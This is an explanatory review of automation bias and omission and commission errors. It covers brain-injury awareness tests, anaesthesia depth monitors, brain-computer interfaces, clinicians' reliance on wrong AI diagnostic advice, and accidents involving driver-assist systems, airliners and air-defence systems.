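About 30% of people with an acute traumatic brain injury die, according to an interview in *New Data on Brain-Injured Patients Are Wake-Up Call for Clinical Ethicists*, and about 70% of those deaths follow a decision to withdraw or withhold life-sustaining treatment. Some of these patients would have died even with treatment. But when doctors withdraw treatment after a false negative, the patient dies before anyone can discover the mistake, so staff can't learn from experience how often a missing response is misleading.

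Cruse and colleagues explain that researchers usually focus on avoiding false positives, partly because an inconclusive result is less likely to change a patient's care, but a survey gives some reason to doubt this. In *Ethical implications of detecting cognitive motor dissociation early after brain injury*, Heinonen, Carmona and colleagues surveyed 85 health professionals and 49 surrogates, who make decisions for unconscious patients. Most of both groups said a positive result would help them decide. If the test detected nothing, the odds that professionals would change their goals for the patient's care were 5.5 times the odds for surrogates. If the professionals meant less treatment, they were taking "not detected" to mean "not there", which is how omission errors arise.

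The survey recorded what people expected to do. Neither it nor the other studies of awareness tests described here gave clinicians a wrong result, so they can't show how often clinicians would follow one. An experiment modelled on the eardrum study could measure this. Neurologists would recommend treatment before and after seeing a fabricated test result. Varying whether the result conflicted with detailed bedside findings would show whether the neurologists were updating reasonably or neglecting better evidence.

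A positive result also affects care. Bodien told HealthDay, in *1 in 4 Brain Injured Patients Who Seem Unresponsive Have 'Covert' Consciousness*, that after a positive result, families had noticed staff speaking to the patient, playing music and watching for subtle movements. These changes would do little harm if the result were false. Continuing intensive treatment that the patient would have refused would be more serious. Even a correct result doesn't guarantee recovery. Hawkins cites a study in which patients with cognitive motor dissociation were over four times as likely as other unresponsive patients to be functionally independent after a year. She also reports that about 60% of patients with the condition don't regain even partial independence, and 15% to 30% never regain consciousness.

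Careful bedside examination is the main independent check on a brain scan. Hawkins describes a patient diagnosed as vegetative who responded on fMRI and then, in a more rigorous examination, showed behavioural signs of awareness too. Hawkins recommends that staff presume every patient with this diagnosis is conscious, whatever the scan shows. This policy protects patients from a false negative when staff decide whether to treat their pain or talk to them. It helps less with decisions about life support, because a conscious patient might want either to continue it or to stop.

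Guidelines leave doctors considerable discretion. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, European guidelines weakly recommend considering these tests alongside other assessments, and US guidelines allow them when bedside findings remain ambiguous.

### Monitors of anaesthetic depth

An anaesthetist has other measurements to compare with a brain reading. The most studied monitor computes the bispectral index (BIS) from EEG recorded on the forehead. *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"* explains that a proprietary algorithm combines several features of the EEG into one number, from 100 for a fully awake patient to 0 for no electrical activity. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery, and may give more anaesthetic if the number rises above that range or less if it falls below.

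The bispectral index (BIS) monitor is meant to prevent patients from waking during an operation and remembering it, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (2026) gives rates of such awareness of one in 19,000 for low-risk patients and up to one in 670 for high-risk groups. *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2011) puts the rate as high as 1% for high-risk patients. Three large trials randomly assigned high-risk patients to BIS monitoring or an alternative.

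| Trial | Patients | Alternative to BIS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | 2,500 | Routine care | Recall in 0.17% with BIS and 0.91% without |
| B-Unaware | 2,000 | Monitoring anaesthetic gas in the breath | Two definite cases in each group |
| BAG-RECALL | 6,041 | Monitoring anaesthetic gas in the breath | BIS no better |

*Awareness During Anaesthesia* reports the B-Aware figures, which amount to about two patients against 11 if the groups were of equal size. *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* reports the B-Unaware result of two cases in each group of nearly 1,000. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, since a few more cases in either group would have changed the comparison. Avidan and colleagues' BAG-RECALL trial was three times as large. WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* reports that alerts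 for high and low gas concentrations were at least as effective as BIS.

These results are compatible because B-Aware compared BIS with routine care, while the two later trials compared it with another monitor that had its own target range. Any number that prompts the anaesthetist to act may help, whatever its source. If so, the trials support monitoring the dose closely, but they do not support the belief that brain readings are better than measurements of exhaled anaesthetic.

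All three trials counted only awareness that patients remembered. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* estimates that patients are conscious but remember nothing in about 5% of operations, over 30 times the 0.15% it gives for awareness with recall. An interview after surgery can't detect those cases, so trials based on recall don't test how well BIS detects them.

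Muscle activity and warming equipment can distort the monitor's reading, as *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* explains, and so can muscle relaxants. The paper cites a study in which three awake volunteers' BIS fell after they received suxamethonium, a muscle relaxant. The drug can therefore lower the reading while also stopping patients from moving to show that they are awake, which is the most obvious check on the reading. An anaesthetist who trusts the reading could then make an omission error.

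The number can also rise misleadingly. The researchers had noticed an abrupt increase after giving suxamethonium, at about the time of intubation, and thought muscle twitching might be the cause. They worried that anaesthetists would delay inserting the breathing tube or give more anaesthetic in response, either of which would be a commission error. The reading can be delayed as well, taking up to a minute to respond when a patient begins to rouse, according to WashU.

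The trials tested the anaesthetist and monitor together, which is the right way to test whether using BIS helps patients. But because they counted outcomes, they don't show how often anaesthetists followed a misleading BIS number when other signs contradicted it. Researchers could look for such cases in the records by finding moments when BIS was in its target range, the gas concentration was low, and the anaesthetist left the dose unchanged.

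### Decoded words as a patient's wish or consent

Some patients who appear unresponsive have answered yes/no questions in a scanner by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". A family may want to ask whether the patient wishes to go on living. Hawkins warns that such answers are a poor basis for informed consent, which normally requires a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Patients tire easily and their attention fluctuates, so she expects only a small subset to be able to consent this way. She still sees value in asking patients about their feelings and needs, because some control may improve their lives.

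An obvious check is to ask yes-or-no questions whose answers the family already knows. Ten questions are too few, because a device giving random answers would get at least seven right about 17% of the time and at least eight right about 5% of the time. Even a good score shows only that the device worked for simple questions in that session. Reversing a question's wording also helps. If the device gives "yes" to both "Do you want to continue treatment?" and "Do you want to stop treatment?", at least one answer is wrong or the patient hasn't understood.

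These checks matter most for patients in a completely locked-in state, who may be conscious but have lost all voluntary movement, including eye movement. In 2017 Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that four such patients had answered yes/no questions through a device that used light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. The journal retracted the paper in 2019, after the German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct. Families who had taken hope from the result could not have found the problem themselves, because the patients had no other way to confirm or deny an answer.

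In 2022 Chaudhary and colleagues reported that a completely locked-in man with ALS had spelled out sentences using electrodes implanted in his brain, at about one letter a minute. This is evidence that at least one person in that state could communicate. It doesn't validate the earlier device, which used a different kind of recording.

Listeners can also misinterpret a patient who produces whole sentences through a brain-computer interface (BCI). Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, points out that people learn which words their device handles well. If a device confuses "p" with "b", its user may choose a different phrase to avoid those sounds. The wording then reflects both what the user wants to say and what the device can manage, so a listener who assumes that every word was freely chosen may read too much into it. A language model that completes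 sentences with likely words can widen the gap between what the user wants to say and the words produced.

Rainey distinguishes producing a sentence from endorsing it. A device may print exactly the words a user intended, and a listener may still interpret them in a way the user would reject. If a patient's device prints "I've had enough" during a meal, a nurse might take it as a comment on the food, and a relative as a wish to stop treatment. To resolve this, the listener can state their interpretation and ask whether the patient endorses it. A patient who can still blink or move a finger can answer without the device, but otherwise the answer passes through the same decoder as the original sentence.

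### Deferring to a device about one's own mind

Meier (*Neuroethics*, 2026) argues that people may defer to a decoder even about their own minds. For example, a person whose speech BCI prints "I'm angry" might decide they must be angry after all. If users deferred in this way, they would no longer be an independent check on the device's errors.

Some evidence on reliance comes from devices that warn users about events in their own brains, such as an approaching epileptic seizure. In interviews, some people with implanted devices said they ignored the warnings because they had lost trust after early predictions proved wrong. Others trusted their device completely and came to feel merged with it. These accounts indicate that both reactions occur, but not how common they are or how often either led to a wrong decision.

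Deferring to a device that predicts seizures can be sensible, because the user may feel nothing beforehand and can later check how often the predictions were right. But no later event settles whether someone was "sad" or "distracted" at a given moment. The device's designers decide what those words mean when they choose which recordings to label with them. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Power to Define Mental States*, a thesis from Emory University, argues that such labels are judgements built on engineers' assumptions, and that they threaten to replace the person's own judgement.

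People can be wrong about their own state, as when a tired driver sincerely feels alert. A person's own report should carry less weight where a performance test can show that it is mistaken, and more where the device's label has been tested only against other people's self-reports.

### Headsets that score attention and fatigue

An EEG headset can turn brain activity into an attention score or a fatigue alert. A driver might use the alert to decide when to rest, and an employer might use the scores to discipline someone or assign shifts. *Mental privacy, self-expression, and hermeneutical injustice* (Zuk, 2024) states that companies across the world already use neurotechnology to monitor attention. This claim is a single line on a conference poster, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is and no evidence that the scores are accurate.

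Validating a fatigue alert would mean testing it in moving vehicles, on drivers whose data weren't used to develop it, against safety measures such as slow reactions or drifting out of lane. Accuracy in a quiet laboratory is a poor substitute because movement, muscle activity and a badly fitting headset all affect EEG. If a test compares rested people at the start of a session with tired people at the end, ordinary changes in EEG signals over time could also look like fatigue.

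Frequent checks also turn a low error rate into many false alarms. Suppose a headset checks for fatigue once a minute and wrongly reports it in 1% of checks. A fully alert driver would get about six false alarms in a ten-hour shift, and a company with 200 such drivers would get about 1,200 a day. Drivers might learn to ignore the alarms, including correct ones. If a poorly fitting headset causes more false alarms, a manager who sees only the weekly totals might wrongly conclude that its wearer is the most tired driver.

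The absence of an alert can also mislead people. A driver makes an omission error by continuing despite heavy eyes and a missed exit because a drowsiness-detecting headset has not sounded an alert. To study this over-reliance, researchers could disable some alerts in a driving simulator and compare how long drivers continue with and without the headset.

Job applicants have less to compare a score with. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score classifying an applicant as emotionally unstable. Horiuchi argues that such a score is an attribution, a claim about the person that may be uncertain or wrong, and not a sample of the person's mind. The employer can still reject the applicant because of it. An employer who rejects everyone with a bad score never sees how those people would have performed, and so never learns which rejections were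 wrong.

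## Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

The studies of brain readings described above rarely tested what doctors do when a device is wrong. Experiments on AI advice have tested this repeatedly, but none involved decoded brain signals.

### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known result comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Twelve of the 40 suggested ratings were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

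The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. A hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would not have noticed that some staff were far more vulnerable to the AI's errors.

The higher figures come from mammograms where the AI's suggestion was right, not from readings without AI. The gap may therefore partly reflect the loss of useful help and partly harder images, so the full 60 points among inexperienced radiologists can't be attributed to wrong advice.

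The artificial setting could have made the radiologists either more or less careful than they are at work. They probably checked less because a careless answer couldn't harm a patient. But the review notes that three errors in every ten suggestions is far more than systems in clinical use make, and frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious. A radiologist who has seen a tool give the right answer 200 times in a row might follow its next mistake more readily than these participants did. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

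Doctors may also defer to wrong advice regardless of who gives it. The review cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. In the cooperation game described earlier, by contrast, people followed advice labelled as AI-generated but not advice labelled as an expert's. This difference may be because doctors routinely consult colleagues.

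### A trial with doctors who had studied AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the doctors access to unmodified recommendations and the other half access to recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

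Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals, a measure of statistical uncertainty.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
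| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of the errors, which were planted in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, accuracy on the cases with errors must have fallen by about 37 points, twice the average difference. Some doctors also never looked at the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

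The result establishes that a 20-hour course did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. It doesn't establish that the course was useless, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. (The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.)

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap between good and partly flawed advice combines the benefit of one with any harm from the other. The flawed advice did almost no net harm if these doctors would have scored 74% alone, but it explains nearly all of the gap if they would have scored 84%. Other research suggests that flawed advice does some harm. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a multicentre randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI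 model.

### Results in other specialties

Some researchers have studied the real errors of working AI systems instead of planting errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a program that had performed well in laboratory tests but was wrong on 9 of the 21 X-ray examinations in their study. Student and qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, each judged whether three of these examinations showed an abnormality.

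The preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called ADIS, which marks sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the program's help and two without.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject recommendations on fictional cases. Participants did not make their own diagnosis first.

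The table shows these results alongside those of the mammography and eardrum experiments. Where researchers measured accuracy before the advice, an arrow points from that figure to the accuracy afterwards.

| Cases | Who decided | AI wrong in | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 40 | 82% | 46% |
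| Eardrums | 259 doctors and medical students | 3 of 21 | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% |
| X-rays | 54 student radiographers | 9 of 21 | 44% → 57% | 59% → 49% |
| X-rays | 40 qualified radiographers | 9 of 21 | 51% → 65% | 69% → 64% |
| Autism referrals | 10 clinicians in training | 2 of 8 | 69% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Autism referrals | 11 fully trained clinicians | 2 of 8 | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |
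| Primary care | 59 nurses and 9 doctors | 11 of 21 | 84% | 50% |

In every row with an arrow, right advice raised accuracy and wrong advice lowered it. The losses range from about 4 points among qualified radiographers to 16 in the eardrum study.

The X-ray figures are less reliable than they look. The "before" answers were about single images and the "after" answers were about whole examinations of two or more images, so seeing the other images may explain some of the change. Rainey and colleagues found a statistically significant change where the AI was right, but not where it was wrong. Participants also noticed that the program was unreliable, and average trust fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups during the study.

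The most striking figure in the table, 0% for trainees who received wrong autism advice, is based on four decisions, so one right answer would have made it 25%. Leroy and colleagues also found that clinicians were right in 57% of decisions with the program and 67% without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

In one of their cases, as in Skitka's simulator, the contrary evidence was in plain view. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while ADIS suggested that the child did not. Four of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the wrong decision, but so did three of the six who read the same notes without the suggestion, so the sentence was easy to overlook even without an AI.

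In the primary care study, a message after each case told participants whether the recommendation had been right, so they could learn that the system was wrong about half the time. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as 57%. On average, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones. The participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own professions, so the result may not represent practising nurses and doctors.

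The pathology experiment doesn't fit the table because the experts estimated percentages. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that AI support reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the switches described earlier, which made 38 right judgements wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones, were about whether a sample was above the 25% cut-off for direct DNA sequencing.

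Both results can be true because the average error can fall while decisions near a cut-off get worse. If a sample contains 70% tumour cells, moving an estimate from 50% to 65% removes a large error without changing the decision about sequencing. If it contains 27%, moving from 28% to 24% adds only two points of error but changes the decision. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because the experts made their two estimates at least two weeks apart and no group repeated the task unaided.

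### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) found much less reliance among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They classified images of skin lesions, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answers.

In 569 cases the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologists abandoned the right answer in 82 of them (14%). In another 1,384 cases the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologists accepted the correction in only 139 (10%). They therefore missed 1,245 right answers by rejecting correct advice, far more than the 82 they lost by accepting wrong advice. Overall, the advice produced a net gain of 57 right answers in these disagreements and raised accuracy across all cases by about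 one percentage point. Copying the AI every time would have produced a net gain of 815 right answers.

The eardrum participants trusted the AI much more but were no better at separating good advice from bad. By Hedman and colleagues' counts, they abandoned 54% of their right answers when the AI disagreed and corrected 51% of their wrong ones. The 51% may be too low because it uses the counts that don't match the study's accuracy table. Across all cases, Küper's dermatologists did rely slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice.

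Other dermatologists have been easier to mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), 12 specialists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time, though this figure has a wide margin of uncertainty. Their overall accuracy still rose from 65.0% to 73.6% with the AI's help.

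### Why the results differ

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In the eardrum study, wrong advice cut medical students' accuracy by about half, from 35% to 17%, and that of doctors with at least 11 years' experience by about a third, from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors also gained slightly more from right advice than the students did (16 percentage points compared with 14), so they didn't resist wrong advice simply by ignoring all advice. In the X-ray study, students and qualified radiographers gained similar amounts from right advice, but students lost more from wrong advice.

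The pathology experiment measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor sign that someone has checked it.

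Wrong advice is harder to reject in difficult cases. The three eardrum photographs with wrong advice were harder than the rest, and participants rated their confidence before seeing the advice at 3.2 out of 6, compared with 4.0 for the other photographs. In the X-ray study, participants were more accurate to begin with on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, and wrong advice did less damage. These results fit the idea that people give up answers they already doubt, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

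How easily doctors can check the AI's advice may also matter. Participants saw each eardrum photograph for 30 seconds and had no other way to examine the ear. The specialists who determined the correct diagnoses also had tympanometry results, which indicate how well an eardrum moves. A doctor with a real patient and the right equipment could perform that test when the AI's suggestion seemed doubtful.

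The review *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that this explains why AI helps more in some tasks than in others. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Having the evidence at hand isn't always enough, since Dratsch's radiologists had each mammogram in front of them and ADIS underlined the sentences behind its suggestion. A person also needs the skill to interpret it.

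Recording an answer before seeing the advice might make people more likely to stick with that answer. The eardrum participants and Küper's dermatologists all answered first, but the eardrum participants abandoned right answers after wrong advice almost four times as often as the dermatologists did. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. Measuring its effect would require an experiment that varied only whether participants answered first.

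### Do the gains outweigh the harm?

Advice can change the result only when the doctor and the AI disagree. If each case has one right answer and doctors change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = c × A − s × D

A is the share of cases where only the AI is right, and D is the share where only the doctor is right. The doctor corrects their answer in a fraction c of the first group and changes a right answer to a wrong one in a fraction s of the second. A − D equals the AI's accuracy minus the doctor's, because cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out.

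If doctors follow right and wrong advice equally often in disagreements, c and s are the same, and the formula becomes:

change in accuracy = c × (AI's accuracy − doctor's accuracy)

The table applies this to doctors who follow the AI in half of their disagreements, roughly as the eardrum participants did.

| AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy alone | Change with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | +5 points |
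| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | −2.5 points |

The same AI, wrong in one case in ten, helps the first doctor and harms the third, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee a benefit. When doctors can't tell which advice is wrong, the advice improves their accuracy only if the AI is more accurate than they are. A doctor who is as accurate as the AI can benefit only by accepting right advice more often than wrong advice.

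Whether the advice helps overall also depends on how much harm each error does, as in the earlier example of 100 cases. If the errors of the doctor and the AI in the first row are independent, the doctor corrects nine answers per 100 cases and spoils four. The advice then does more harm than good if a spoiled answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a corrected one would have been. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the doctor corrects about ten answers and spoils fewer than one, so a spoiled answer would have to be about 12 times as harmful. Following the AI more often would increase the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers in the same proportion.

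A very accurate AI can also bring little benefit if doctors rarely accept its corrections. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which the review describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, anchored on a first impression or rejected good advice.

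### Evidence from patient care

The experiments above mostly tested wrong suggestions. The review also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it measured omission errors directly among professionals.

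Such errors do not necessarily make the AI harmful overall. If it misses ten of 100 cancers, the readers would find about seven of those ten without the AI and four with it. Finding four more of the 90 cancers that the AI marked would make up for this loss.

A large trial in Sweden suggests that the gains can exceed the losses in practice. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The review summarises the results:

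| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last row is an important check on omission errors, because a cancer that screening misses may cause symptoms before the next round. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate with AI support was not unacceptably higher. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

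In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors also did better with AI assistance. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. This trial and MASAI are the strongest evidence that AI assistance can improve medical decisions despite its errors. But both measured the combined performance of doctors and AI, so they don't show how often doctors followed a wrong output or whether their own skills declined over time.

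Other systems in use have performed much worse. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI had high sensitivity for skin cancer, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. This is partly deliberate. The designers may have the AI label a lesion as melanoma even if it estimates a 95% chance that the lesion is harmless, because missing a melanoma is so dangerous. A dermatologist who takes the label as the most likely diagnosis might therefore remove harmless moles.

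Wrong outputs can be as common in practice as in experiments where researchers plant them. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who saw one patient at a time were unlikely to notice how often it was wrong.

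The evaluation indicates that staff should have relied little on the absence of an alert, though it did not measure how they responded. The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Together with the rate of false alerts, these figures imply that sepsis occurred in about 6.6% of all hospital stays and about 5.4% of those without an alert.

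## Pilots, soldiers and officials who rely on automated advice

Hospital staff who wait for a sepsis alert can overlook a patient the software didn't flag, and a driver whose car steers itself can similarly overlook a truck. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare failures in cars, airliners and air-defence systems. They argue that automation bias depends on what users know about a system, how engineers design it, and how organisations train people to use it. Their cases and the experiments described below concern automated systems and AI advice, not decoded brain signals.

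Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the automation. Investigators also usually find several causes. In some of the best-known cases, the crew was trying to counteract the automation or had missed its correct indications.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot struck the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had not reacted because of "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". This was an omission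 error, since the car did not respond to the truck and the car's driver did not notice it either.

Kahn and colleagues write that the driver was watching a film and had ignored warnings to hold the wheel. The NTSB's statement of the cause mentions inattention but no film, and the car's data suggest he did respond to warnings, though barely. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, each time after a warning.

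Familiarity with the system doesn't prevent such lapses. Kahn and colleagues quote an email that Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote after testing Autopilot shortly before the crash. He wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

The NTSB has since cited overreliance in other fatal crashes, including two involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

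| Crash | System | Other causes and contributing factors the NTSB named |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Tesla Autopilot | Truck driver's failure to give way |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Tesla Autopilot | Truck driver's failure to give way, Tesla's design, weak federal oversight |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Distraction, probably by the navigation system |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Alcohol, probable phone use, speeding, Ford's design |

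CNN (2026) reports that in both Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered around the stationary vehicles ahead. The San Antonio crash is the clearer example of overreliance, because the Philadelphia crash could have happened in any car. According to the NTSB, that driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

Design contributed to several of these crashes. In the Delray Beach case, the NTSB criticised Tesla for letting drivers disengage from driving and for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, closed its first evaluation of Autopilot, which covered about 44,000 cars, after seven months (NHTSA, 2017). Kahn and colleagues report that it later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable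 driver misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, and four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

Because these investigations start from crashes, they can't establish how often drivers look away without harm, or whether partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes.

### Airliners whose crews did not follow the automation

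Airbus and Boeing give pilots different amounts of authority. An Airbus has hard limits, so its computers reject commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. A Boeing has soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches safe when a manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots. They illustrate the risks with crashes of both makes, but none is a simple case of automation bias.

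Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to help prevent stalls, and had told pilots too little about it. The design allowed one faulty sensor reading to activate MCAS, and in both crashes such a reading led it to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots were resisting the automation, so over-reliance does not describe these crashes. An NTSB review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that pilots did not respond to MCAS as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard.

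Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the crew then put the aircraft into a stall. A stall warning sounded, but the pilots did not recover from the stall. Failing to act on a correct warning is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias, although Kahn and colleagues note that many other alerts made the situation very hard to understand. They also report concerns that Airbus's automated protections had left pilots with too little practice at flying without them.

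The French investigators' final report raises the possibility of a commission error. It lists the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, as one of the contributing factors because its indications may have convinced the crew that their actions were right. The recordings do not show whether the pilots were following it.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down with guided missiles. Both offer similar levels of automation, from manual identification of each radar track to a mode in which the system fires unless someone stops it. The Army and Navy use them differently, and Kahn and colleagues link this to the different mistakes their crews made.

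| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | Sailors identify tracks, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills | Emphasis on the sailor's responsibility |
| Accident | Two friendly jets shot down in 2003 | An airliner shot down in 1988 |
| System's output | Wrong identification | Largely correct |
| Crew's error | Accepting the output | Misreading or overlooking it |

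During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people. In some of the Patriot incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so on a wrongly identified track, which is a commission error. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to doctrine, training and Patriot's earlier success, which had taught crews to trust it. (They also count an incident in which an American jet fired on a Patriot battery, but no Patriot crew accepted a wrong output in that case.)

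The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, found a series of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays and software. Britain's investigation found that the Patriot system had classified the British jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It also found that the equipment meant to identify the jet as friendly may not have been working. The Patriot crew had little time and no easy way to check the classification.

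In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. According to the Navy's investigation, the recorded data did show a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but a sailor also reported a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

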